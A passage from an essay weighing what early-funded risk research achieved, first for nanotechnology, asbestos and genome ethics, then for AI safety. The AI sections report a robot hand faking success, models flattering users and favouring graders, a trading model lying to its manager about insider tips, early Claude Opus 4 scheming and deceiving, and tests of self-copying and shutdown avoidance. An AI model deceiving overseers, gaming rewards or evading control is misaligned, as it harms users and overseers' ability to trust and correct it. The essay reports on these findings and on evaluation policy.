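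Gee and Greenberg also describe a problem they call the "latency lacuna". By the time doctors can measure the harm from past exposure, employers have usually reduced the dust, so they can say that the findings no longer apply. A London doctor told a British government inquiry in 1906 that asbestos factories were now taking considerable trouble to control dust, and others repeated the argument for decades. The low exposures in today's nanotube factories are reassuring, but they could lead people to wrongly dismiss findings about past exposure in the same way.

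### Five other explanations

Most nanomaterials may not be very dangerous at the levels people encounter. The mild effects in most worker studies fit this explanation, as does experts' continuing disagreement over whether titanium dioxide in food does any harm. This is probably a large part of why little harm has been recorded, but it does not apply to long, rigid nanotubes, which cause cancer in rats.

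For nanotubes, the small market is a better explanation. Hansen, Maynard and colleagues cite a consultancy's estimate that the world made 65 tonnes of nanotubes and nanofibres in 2006, worth about €144 million. The consultancy forecast sales of over €3 billion by 2010, which meant more than doubling every year, and the industry fell well short of such forecasts. Another estimate put nanotube production at 900 tonnes in 2003, so nobody knew the true figure. The world produced 2 million tonnes of asbestos in 1998, more than 2,000 times the higher estimate. At the scale of nanotube production, a material as harmful per tonne as asbestos might cause too few cases for anyone to notice.

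Market size explains less about silver and titanium dioxide, which reached far more people than nanotubes did. An American inventory of consumer products said to contain nanomaterials grew from 212 products in March 2006 to 1,317 in March 2011, and many of those products used nanoscale silver. Risk research could also have helped keep the nanotube market small, if worrying findings put off buyers. But Bayer gave commercial reasons when it stopped making nanotubes, and there is no good evidence that toxicology held back sales in general.

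Toxicologists who already studied fine particles would have done some of the research anyway. By 1992, Günter Oberdörster's group had reported that surface area predicted lung damage in rats better than mass did. Other scientists were comparing nanotubes with asbestos in print by 2001, the first year of the NNI. BASF, Bayer and Nanocyl later ran inhalation studies of their own products, although early tests by government scientists may have prompted those studies. Without public money, the gaps would most likely have been in work that no single company had much reason to fund, such as NIOSH's method of measuring nanotubes in air.

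Existing chemical law, rather than funded research, could well explain the American rules on nanotubes, since the EPA could already review nanotubes as new chemicals. It explains little about the rules on nanoscale versions of familiar substances, which escaped that review. The evidence on the 2016 reform of TSCA is mixed. Bosso reports that chemical companies and environmental groups came to support reform partly because of the wave of new nanomaterials. But large companies such as DuPont had another reason, since they already had to meet the European Union's stricter law, and concern about new materials could have arisen without funded studies of their toxicity.

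The last explanation is that companies feared a repeat of the backlash against genetically modified crops. That fear could have produced both the research money and corporate caution, so the two could have risen together even if the research had no effect. Fear of a backlash explains companies' public commitments better than conditions in their factories. In 2005, the heads of DuPont and Environmental Defense announced their joint work on nanotechnology under the headline "Let's Get Nanotech Right". If fear had made the whole industry careful, its factories should have looked unusually safe, but surveys found mostly ordinary precautions. Hansen, Maynard and colleagues recount a *Washington Post* reporter's visit to a nanomaterial company in 2006, where dust covered workers' masks as they emptied buckets of fresh powder.

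### The United States and the European Union

One way to separate the effect of research from that of other causes is to compare places with similar science but different laws. American and European toxicologists read the same journals and tested shared samples through the OECD. But until 2016, the EPA had to show that a chemical might pose an unreasonable risk before it could require the tests that would reveal that risk. Hansen, Maynard and colleagues call this "a classic regulatory paradox". The EU's REACH regulation instead follows the principle "no data, no market".

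The outcomes differed too. The European Union banned titanium dioxide from food in 2022, while American regulators, who had access to the same studies, kept it legal. Law and politics probably explain most of the difference. Bosso traces the stricter European laws to earlier crises, including the outbreaks of "mad cow" disease in the 1990s, rather than to nanotechnology research.

Strong evidence of harm also failed to secure broad restrictions on asbestos in the United States. The dangers of asbestos were among the best established in industrial medicine, but in 1991 a federal court severely narrowed the EPA's power to restrict it. By 2016, the agency had not tried again to use TSCA to take any substance off the market.

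This comparison shows that research does not guarantee protection, but it cannot show what either government would have done without research, because both funded it, though not equally. By Maynard's count, European governments spent nearly twice as much on highly relevant risk research.

Even a country that funded no risk research would not show what happens without it, because that country could use other countries' results. Australia tightened its rules in January 2011, when it stopped applying several small-quantity exemptions to new nanoscale chemicals. Its regulators could draw on toxicology that the United States and Europe had paid for.

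### Nanotubes and asbestos

Asbestos is a historical comparison because it first came into use without any programme of early risk research. But the length of the delay depends on the starting date.

| Material | First warning | Protection | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos | 1898: British factory inspectors report harm from the dust | 1931: British dust regulations | 33 |
| Asbestos | 1911: experiments with rats | 1931: British dust regulations | 20 |
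| Asbestos | 1928: government inquiry begins | 1931: British dust regulations | 3 |
| Nanotubes | 1990: rat studies of other ultrafine particles | 2010: EPA rules on two nanotubes | 20 |
| Nanotubes | 2004: first animal tests | 2010: EPA rules on two nanotubes | 6 |
| Nanotubes | 2004: first animal tests | 2013: NIOSH's recommended limit | 9 |

Gee and Greenberg start with the inspector Lucy Deane, who described the "evil effects" of asbestos dust in 1898. In 1906 a French inspector reported about 50 deaths among female asbestos textile workers. By Gee and Greenberg's account, governments ignored a clear warning for a generation.

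Bartrip (1998), in *Too little, too late?*, answers that this is hindsight. The inspectors' remarks were a few lines in very long reports, such as the less than six lines on asbestos in the 536 pages of 1899. In Bartrip's view, there was no compelling medical evidence until the late 1920s, and the government then acted quickly. If so, regulators were no slower with asbestos than with nanotubes once they had good evidence.

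The fairest comparison starts with animal experiments in both cases, and on that basis regulation took 6 years for nanotubes and 20 for asbestos. Regulators also acted on nanotubes at a much earlier stage of harm. By the time Britain regulated asbestos dust, a government study of 363 workers had found asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, in 66% of those who had worked with asbestos for at least 20 years. The EPA restricted nanotubes before anyone had identified a comparable disease in workers.

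However, much besides research funding had changed over that century. By 2004, the EPA had a chemical law to apply and toxicologists had the experience of asbestos. In 1979, long before any nanotechnology programme, Britain's Health and Safety Executive predicted that asbestos substitutes made of similarly long, thin, durable fibres would probably cause cancer. The International Agency for Research on Cancer later confirmed this for some synthetic fibres. Regulators could therefore apply the lesson of asbestos to a new material without a special programme.

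Hansen, Maynard and colleagues cite a 1977 study of 45 public alarms about technology, which gives a rough idea of the usual delay. Institutions typically struggled with the problem for one or two decades. By that standard, six to nine years was fairly quick. But those cases predate most modern chemical law, so we can't tell from them how much of the improvement came from early research.

Even the protection introduced in 1931 was weak. British authorities brought only two prosecutions under the asbestos regulations between then and 1968, so the date a rule began doesn't show when workers stopped breathing dust.

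### The genome programme and the 2008 law

The Human Genome Project mapped and sequenced human DNA between 1990 and 2003, and its American funders set aside part of its budget for research on ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI). *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022) explains that the National Institutes of Health began with 3% and reached 5% in 1991. Congress made 5% the legal minimum in 1993, a guarantee that nanotechnology's ELSI research never had. By 2020, the genome programme had about $22 million a year for ELSI research.

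One concern was that insurers or employers might use genetic tests to reject people. There was some evidence that this happened, but not that it was widespread. In a 1996 survey of 332 members of genetic support groups with a disorder in the family, 22% believed that they or a relative had been refused health insurance because of it, and 13% that they had been denied a job or had lost one. These accounts were self-reported and came from families at unusually high risk.

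In 2008, Congress passed the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act, which bars health insurers and employers from discriminating based on genetic information. Dolan and colleagues count it among the concrete results of ELSI research. NHGRI, the federal institute that runs the programme, also said in 2014 that the research had helped lead to the law. But NHGRI has an interest in crediting its own programme, and Dolan works at a centre it funds.

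DeWeese's *The ELSI Research Program and Genetic Nondiscrimination Legislation* provides a better test. The programme's working group and a national breast cancer initiative held workshops on discrimination in insurance (1995) and at work (1996), and drafted recommendations for lawmakers. DeWeese compared these recommendations with bills introduced in Congress in 1999 and 2000, and surveyed people involved in writing the policy. She concluded that the programme had made a "substantial impact" on the bills.

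This is good evidence that lawmakers used the recommendations, but it does not show that the 2008 law depended on them. A bill can match a recommendation because both reflect ideas already in circulation. Some of the people DeWeese surveyed had worked for the programme, and the bills she studied predate the law by at least eight years.

Other accounts emphasise political persistence. In Slaughter (2013), the congresswoman who had sponsored such bills since 1995 thanks her chief of staff for "tireless work" on the law over many years. The American College of Physicians' *Genomics victory marks end of government service for its main proponent* (2008) gives the leading role to Francis Collins, the director of NHGRI. Collins had a reason to want the law even without an ELSI programme, since fear of discrimination could keep people from taking part in genetic research. In the 1996 survey, 9% said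 they had refused genetic testing because of this fear.

ELSI work probably gave arguments and wording to people who already wanted the law, but it has not been shown to have made the law pass, or pass sooner. The recommendations also came from a policy group, which the agencies funded from their administrative budgets, and not from the research grants funded by the set-aside. The group's chair, Lori Andrews, resigned in 1996, accusing NHGRI of interfering with the group's budget and positions, and the group's advisory role had ended by 1997.

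Social research on a technology such as nanotechnology is easier to use when somebody has the job of turning it into proposals, and more money would not necessarily have achieved the same thing. Bioethics Today's *Nanoethics* compares $42.6 million in one year for nanotechnology's societal research, much of it apparently education, with $125 million for the genome institute's entire programme on ethical, legal and social implications until 2003. The comparison is limited because the problem in genetics was unusually well suited to legislation. Congress could forbid a specific use of genetic test results, whereas the risks of nanomaterials vary from one material to the next.

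### Synthetic biology

Synthetic biologists design and build new biological parts and organisms, often from DNA they order from specialist companies. In 2009, groups of these suppliers agreed to check orders for sequences from dangerous germs, and the US government issued voluntary guidance the following year. Companies can evidently adopt a safeguard without decades of risk research to justify it.

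Companies selling made-to-order DNA had conditions that nanomaterial makers lacked. Four of them controlled about 80% of the market, and large drug companies, which were important customers, pressed them to screen orders. By contrast, there were about 2,000 nanotechnology companies in 2010, making very different products. The 2001 anthrax attacks had also made the danger of misused biology obvious without toxicology research. In any case, synthetic biology is not an independent comparison, because social scientists had brought methods to it from nanotechnology.

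### Reassurance, delay and money for enforcement

Risk research can also do harm, which a fair estimate of its effect would have to subtract. Officials can cite the research as a reason not to worry, although a larger research budget does not show whether a material is safe. In March 2010, Aol News published a series alleging that the government was neglecting the dangers of nanoparticles. Bosso reports that the NNI's coordination office replied that risk-research funding had grown from $34.8 million in 2005 to $91.6 million in 2010, and called the risk found so far "essentially theoretical".

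Critics also accused the genome programme of manufacturing public acceptance. Dolan and colleagues relay Andrews's claim that James Watson, who set up the programme as the genome project's first director, wanted a group that would "talk and talk and never get anything done". Andrews had fallen out with the programme's leaders, so this is not a neutral account. Still, researchers who depend on a technology's promoters for money have a reason to avoid awkward conclusions. Winner warned Congress in 2003 that professional bioethicists "rarely say 'no'".

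There is less evidence that such reassurance worked. The American citizens' forum on human enhancement, for example, left its participants more worried. No study has shown that risk research lulled the public or regulators into accepting a material they would otherwise have rejected.

Delay is a more serious concern. Hansen, Maynard and colleagues warned of "paralysis by analysis", in which governments keep asking for more studies instead of acting on those they have. They noted that about twenty years had passed since the first rat studies of ultrafine particles. In the case of asbestos, Gee and Greenberg cite a Dutch estimate that a ban in 1965 instead of 1993 would have spared the Netherlands about 34,000 victims.

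Whether uncertainty delays a decision depends largely on who has to prove what. The EPA restricted new nanotubes because data were missing, but for nanoscale versions of existing chemicals, a call for more research could postpone a decision indefinitely. Early restrictions will also limit some materials that turn out to be harmless.

Research may also have taken money from enforcement. But most federal EHS money went to agencies that do not regulate products, and without the risk programme they would probably have funded other research rather than factory inspections. The trade-off is more plausible at the EPA, which does regulate products. In 2011, its inspector general found that the agency had no formal process for sharing the information on nanomaterials that it might require from companies. Better administration might have done more good than another toxicology grant, but nobody has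 shown that the research budget caused this shortcoming.

### The evidence for each route

The table uses the three grades of evidence. Grade 1 means an output exists, grade 2 means a decision-maker used it, and grade 3 means the decision would have differed without it. No route has secure grade 3 evidence of a large change.

| Route | Best-documented effect | Grade | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
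| Toxicology and workplace limits | NIOSH lowered its proposed nanotube limit from 7 to 1 microgram per cubic metre once its chemists could measure that amount | 2 for having a limit; close to 3 for the figure | Industry studies and older particle research could have supported some limit |
| American chemical law | The EPA placed conditions on new nanotubes | 2 | The EPA already had standard precautions for hazardous dusts |
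| European food law | The European Union withdrew titanium dioxide as a food additive | 2, with some evidence for 3 | European law allows a ban when safety remains uncertain |
| Social scientists in laboratories | Researchers resumed wearing lab coats, and a student changed to a less harmful material | 2, with some evidence for 3 on small changes | Researchers often change their methods anyway, and the social scientists recorded their own successes |
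| Ethics centres | Some European funders adopted responsible innovation | 1, with some evidence for 2 | European scholars already held similar ideas |
| Public dialogues | A British funder used the public's views to choose topics for a nanomedicine call | 2 | Researchers, doctors and companies also advised on the choice |

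## What early-funded AI safety research has changed so far

Most of the toxicologists and ethicists who studied nanotechnology worked outside the companies that made the materials. Many AI safety researchers work inside the companies that build the leading AI models, and most of the others need those companies' cooperation to test unreleased models. These close ties make it easier to trace an idea from research to use, but it is harder to say what would have happened without safety funding, because the companies also had commercial reasons to want some of the results.

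### How much funders spend

The first grants were small. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, gave about $7 million to 37 projects, mostly from a donation by Elon Musk. In 2017 the foundation Open Philanthropy granted $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), estimated that the world spent between $10 million and $50 million in 2020 on reducing AI risk.

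Philanthropists now give far more. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, is still the largest funder and was on course to more than double its AI safety grants between 2025 and 2026. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, directed over $60 million to the field in 2025, and its published running total rose by $177 million in the first half of 2026. The Swiss foundation Macroscopic planned to give up to $100 million in 2026, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to give $20 million to $40 million. Even without Coefficient Giving, these 2026 figures add up to about $300 million, so a philanthropic total in the high hundreds of millions for the year is plausible. Nobody has an exact figure, because some grants are private and others pass through two funders and are counted twice.

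Some recipients have also been planning on a larger scale. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports that funding commitments to the research nonprofit for 2025 would pay for a significant expansion. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, was seeking about $5 million for each of its main lines of work in 2026 (METR, 2025).

Governments spend less. Britain's AI Security Institute, the largest public body of its kind, has had a budget of about £66 million a year, and its American counterpart has had roughly $10 million. In 2025 the European Commission offered contracts worth about €9 million for technical help with AI safety.

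The companies' own spending is the largest unknown. In 2023 OpenAI promised a new safety team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team broke up within a year, and *Fortune* reported that it had never received close to that share.

Any estimate of safety's share of AI research is rough. OpenAI reportedly spent $6.7 billion on research and development in the first half of 2025. If philanthropies and governments together spent $400 million on AI safety that year, which is a guess, that would equal about 3% of OpenAI's annual rate and probably less than 1% of the whole industry's. Safety work inside companies could raise the share to a few per cent. In 2024 the Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, classed a similar share of AI research articles, about 2%, as safety research. By comparison, American agencies spent around 4% of their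 nanotechnology funding on environmental, health and safety research.

Maynard and the auditors found that a nanotechnology project could count as risk research while mainly serving the product. AI has the same counting problem, because the best-known result of its safety research is also one of the industry's most useful commercial methods.

### Learning from human feedback

Safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, wrote *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) to address a problem with how people tell a machine what to do. In reinforcement learning, a system tries different actions and learns to repeat those that earn a high numerical reward. Programmers can write a formula for the reward when the goal is a high score in a video game, but not when it is a helpful answer or a graceful movement. If they use a crude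 substitute, the system may learn to earn a high reward without doing what they wanted.

The 2017 method replaces the formula with human judgements:

1. The system attempts the task, and the software records short clips of its behaviour.
2. A person looks at two clips and picks the better one.
3. A second model, called the reward model, learns to give each clip a score that predicts these choices. The predicted probability that a person prefers clip A to clip B is e^r(A) ÷ (e^r(A) + e^r(B)), where r is the score. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the probability is about 73%.
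4. The system practises to raise its score from the reward model, and people compare clips of the new behaviour.

The researchers taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips using about 900 such comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. In an early failure, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to succeed.

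OpenAI's researchers then applied the method to language, first to writing summaries and later to following instructions in general. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the result, InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the model's answers. The researchers trained a reward model on the rankings and used it to adjust the company's existing language model, GPT-3, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. The contractors preferred the answers of an adjusted model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Adjusting even the largest version took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3 originally.

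When OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, it wrote that it had used the same methods as for InstructGPT, apart from slight differences in data collection. Other leading companies adopted similar training. This is secure grade 2 evidence because the developer itself named the method and some of the same researchers worked on both the 2017 and 2022 papers. No nanotoxicologist had a comparable effect on how companies designed a product.

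The laboratories mostly funded this research themselves. Open Philanthropy made its grant to OpenAI only about three months before the 2017 paper appeared, so the grant could have paid for little of that work, though it may have helped with later research.

#### Did it speed up commercial AI?

Critics within the safety field argue that the method did harm by making language models good enough to sell. GPT-3 often followed a question with more questions, or produced offensive text, and few people would have used it as an assistant. ChatGPT attracted a huge number of users, Microsoft reportedly agreed to invest $10 billion in OpenAI soon afterwards, and Google rushed to release a rival. If safety researchers made that race start sooner, they also shortened the time available to solve harder safety problems.

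Paul Christiano, the 2017 paper's lead author, replied in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) that the method had made only a modest difference to the pace of AI, because simpler techniques, such as training a model to imitate good answers, worked nearly as well at the time. Christiano argued that other people would have had more reason to develop the method as models improved and it became more valuable. He also argued that researchers needed a basic way of making models follow human wishes before they could study where it fails, for example when a person cannot tell whether an answer is right.

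Some evidence supports Christiano. In 2022, OpenAI sold a popular model trained on example answers and highly rated outputs, without reinforcement learning. Other scientists had also taught machines from human preferences before 2017. On the other hand, Meta released Galactica, a language model for scientists, without this kind of training two weeks before ChatGPT. Meta withdrew the public demonstration after three days because people had shown how readily the model produced confident falsehoods. The comparison is weak because Galactica differed from ChatGPT in other ways too, but it suggests that a large model alone was not enough for a successful product.

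The research probably brought useful chatbots forward by months rather than years. This is some grade 3 evidence that it affected timing, and weaker evidence that the industry would look very different today without it. The effect counts as shaping the technology even if critics are right that the research did harm.

The method also left part of the original problem unsolved. A model that learns from people's approval can learn to flatter them, and in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update because it flattered users. Reinforcement learning now uses many other sources of reward, including automatic graders. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) summarises joint work with OpenAI in which models increasingly favoured a grader's preferences over users' instructions as such training went on. The robot hand that fooled the camera in 2017 was a simple version of this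 problem.

### Tests for dangerous abilities

In the other line of work, researchers studied what a model could do if someone misused it or if it acted against its developer's wishes. METR began in 2022 as a project of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Christiano founded, and became independent the following year. Apollo Research, a British organisation that studies whether models deceive the people overseeing them, was one year old in May 2024 (Apollo Research, 2024).

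In early 2023, METR's staff tested early versions of GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude to see whether a model could get money, copy itself to other computers and avoid being shut down. They concluded that these versions could not do this reliably. The tests were informal pilots, and the evaluators had signed confidentiality agreements, lacked the access a proper audit would need, and had no formal role in deciding whether to release the models.

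Apollo's first well-known demonstration was for the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Its researchers had a language model act as a stock trader, pressured it to make money and gave it an insider tip. The model sometimes traded on the tip and then lied about it to its manager. The scenario was artificial, so it could not show how often this would happen in real use, but it gave officials a concrete example of a risk that had been mostly theoretical.

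*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposed two kinds of test for AI models. One would measure whether a model has a dangerous ability, such as helping someone make a weapon, and the other whether it tends to use its abilities harmfully. Developers would use the results in decisions about training, release and security. The paper's co-authors included people from DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the Alignment Research Center, so they already had colleagues who could adopt the tests.

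### From tests to company policy

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy. If tests showed that a model's capabilities had crossed a given threshold, the company would need stronger protection against theft and misuse before going further. Anthropic thanked METR, then called ARC Evals, for originating the broader framework that inspired its approach. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published a similar document in May 2024. That same month, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish their own frameworks.

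Anthropic's acknowledgement is good grade 2 evidence. GovAI, a British research institute, offers a less specific example. Its annual report for 2025 describes growing demand for its experts' advice, including from AI companies writing safety and security policies.

These policies have affected at least some decisions. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its third level of safeguards because its tests could no longer rule out that the model would help someone with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. The company added filters against such requests and tighter security for the model. Without a threshold and a test, it would have had less reason to act then. This comes close to grade 3 for one company's working practice, although Anthropic itself wrote the policy, ran the tests and judged the result.

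Apollo, an outside evaluator, had a less certain effect on the same model. It tested an early version and advised against releasing it, even for use inside Anthropic, because the model schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic reported this advice in the document it published with the model, and added that its own staff had seen similar problems and largely corrected them in the final version. Anthropic might therefore have made the same changes without Apollo.

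Outside testing had by then become routine at OpenAI too. The company named METR, Apollo, Pattern Labs and two government institutes among its outside testers in survey answers published by the Future of Life Institute (2025). It had given assessors early versions of o3 as well as the final candidate. For GPT-5, it arranged outside tests in areas including scheming, the subversion of oversight, laboratory planning and cyberattacks.

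A company can also rewrite a voluntary policy. In the second version of its framework, first applied to the release of o3, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

### From company policy to law

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) and the European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) took up many of the same ideas. The California law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The European code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act.

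| Researchers' idea | California's law | European code |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Large developers must publish how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk | Signatories define levels of risk and decide in advance which are acceptable |
| Loss of control | Catastrophic risk includes harm from a model that evades its developer's or user's control | Loss of control is one of four risks that signatories must always assess |
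| Deception of overseers | A developer must report a model that deceives it to subvert monitoring, if this materially raises catastrophic risk | Signatories consider a model's tendency to deceive when they assess risk |
| Outside evaluation | Large developers must disclose how far outside evaluators took part | Signatories should use independent evaluators, with some exceptions |

The clause on deception is the clearest sign of safety research's influence in either text. California's lawmakers exempted deception that occurs in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". They would have had little reason to do so unless they knew researchers ran such tests. By 2025 most of the evidence that models could deceive their developers came from experiments, so lawmakers are unlikely to have got the idea for the clause from ordinary accidents.

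People from the safety field also took part in the drafting. Markus Anderljung of GovAI was a vice-chair of the group that wrote the European code, and METR provides technical assistance to the European AI Office, which oversees the code. California's law followed a stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had funded, co-sponsored that bill.

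This is strong grade 2 evidence for both texts. Some regulation was likely even without the research, because ChatGPT had made AI a political issue and officials already worried about biological weapons and cyberattacks. The European Commission's original 2021 proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models, and legislators added the rules on "systemic risk" only after ChatGPT's release. But without the evaluators' work, legislators would probably have written less about models escaping control or deceiving their developers, which is some grade 3 evidence that the research affected the content of the rules.

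The effect on working practice is smaller so far. The companies with the most advanced AI models had already published frameworks, and California's law mainly makes it harder to abandon them. A large developer must follow the framework it publishes or risk a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but it chooses most of the thresholds itself. Under American chemical law, by contrast, the EPA can set the conditions for a new nanotube.

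### Evaluators inside the companies

Until 2026, outside evaluators usually tested a nearly finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this misses harm a model could do earlier, while only the developer's staff are using it. A company's safety also depends on its monitoring and on how it responds to warnings, which nobody can assess from the model alone. Models may also recognise a test and behave differently.

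The terms could also give companies control over what evaluators published. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published account of its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic could likewise have vetoed publication of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which three METR researchers wrote working only from the company's internal report. Anthropic removed nothing from the review.

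In September 2026 the leaders of several AI companies promised to give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first arrangement, with METR, on October 15. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six of METR's staff received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams. Like STIR, this arrangement puts outsiders among the researchers, but METR's staff are there to reach a public judgement.

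OpenAI followed on November 16 with four organisations, which it named in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms vary.

| Evaluator | Access | Publication and the company's powers |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, with access similar to that of the company's risk teams | METR publishes its findings. Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions in agreed categories, and decides what falls within them |
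| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data, records and staff | Two reports. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, with a few models, their raw reasoning and selected internal tests | One report, on released models only. OpenAI may ask for redactions of non-public information |
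| METR at OpenAI | Versions, transcripts and monitoring records from the largest reinforcement-learning run | METR sets its priorities within the agreed scope. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly advice to OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published along the way |

Transluce's access to OpenAI has considerable limits. According to the nonprofit's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access. Transluce will study at least one model that only OpenAI uses but may not publish those results. The full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce warned that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

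In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of evaluators but concluded that the terms fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September. He also thought Goodfire's role looked much like contract work. According to the terms he quotes, Apollo's staff cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell them unless the company formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo's staff may report the refusal.

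#### What the first assessment found

In November, METR published the first major result, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment, holding about fifteen interviews and studying internal data on computing, staffing and AI use. The team accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment.

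They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. They attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI itself. An outsider with only published benchmark scores could hardly have estimated AI's share.

But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe in general terms what was missing, but readers cannot check the reasoning. When a British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, declined for Anthropic to supply the full version.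 She accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify.

METR still used its position to disagree with Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts the company's judgement that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but the reviewers thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Outside reviewers are useful for findings like this because a company has an interest in deciding that it has not reached its own threshold.

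Evaluators' research clearly influenced the form of these arrangements, because evaluators had argued for earlier and deeper access well before the companies agreed to it. Model misbehavior had more influence on the timing. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra describes a wave of incidents in which models misbehaved, after which both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training. The companies made their September promises in that atmosphere. Major change came only after something close to a crisis, as Bosso had expected of nanotechnology law. The change in access is therefore grade 2. The case for grade 3 is weak because there is not yet public evidence that an embedded team has caused a company to delay or redesign a model.

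Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such teams may achieve little if they lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on companies' decisions. More basically, Cotra notes that nobody has settled how to measure the risk of losing control of AI. A model may score well on a test of alignment (whether it pursues its developers' intended goals) only because training taught it to do well on such tests. Toxicologists studying nanotubes also had difficulties, but they could measure the dose by weight.

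Access to models is a bigger obstacle to independent assessment than money. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR takes no payment for its assessments, and lists several it made of Chinese models without the developers' involvement. METR could do this because the developers had released the models for anyone to run. Companies still decide who can assess their unreleased models.

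### Shared knowledge, unequal practice

METR and Apollo have both argued publicly that testing a finished model is not enough, but outside evaluators still work on different terms at different companies, which suggests that lack of knowledge is not the main constraint. Anthropic gave METR's team access close to that of its own staff, and a month later OpenAI agreed to much less for Transluce. Transluce plans to describe its working conditions using a public standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, which should make such differences easier to compare. California's law requires large developers to disclose what part outside evaluators played, but not to give them any particular access, so for now each company sets its own terms. Engeman's survey found a similar gap between free guidance and practice among nanomaterial companies.

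The tests differ as well. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, the chief policy officer of the AI company Hugging Face, said in October 2026 that inconsistent methods make evaluators' results hard to compare. An evaluator who tests only the model may also miss the effect of the software around it, which can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. So if one company's model does better than another's, the cause may be the test rather than the developer's use of safety research. Grade 2 evidence for a particular piece of research would require a developer to show that it had used the method, and grade 3 evidence would require someone to train similar models with and without it.

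## What the nanotechnology record predicts for AI safety funding

Andrew Maynard, who had disputed the American government's count of its own risk research, later wrote a commentary with Sean Dudley for *Nature Nanotechnology* comparing nanotechnology with AI, which they summarised in an article for The Conversation. They write that nanotechnology was the AI of twenty years ago. Its promoters promised a new industrial revolution, its critics feared for jobs, and there were stories of grey goo ending the world.

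Maynard and Dudley think agencies were right to involve activists, educators and other people who were not experts in nanotechnology. In their view, the resulting partnerships and standards helped the technology thrive. They consider it a mistake that AI policy has relied mostly on company heads and technical experts.

The record supports part of this. The 74 Americans who discussed human enhancement in 2008 learned the material and gave sensible advice, but nobody with power had to act on it. Maynard and Dudley also judge success partly by whether nanotechnology prospered, which it might have done without any of these efforts. Maynard had co-chaired the government's working group on the technology's health and environmental effects, so he was partly judging efforts he had taken part in.

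The World Economic Forum (2017) drew a different lesson from a Greenpeace campaigner, who wished he had spent less time worrying about the "ology" and more time working out which dangers were real. "We probably lost ten years because of this," he said. That figure is his guess, but Shumpert's group found the same fault in the ethics literature.

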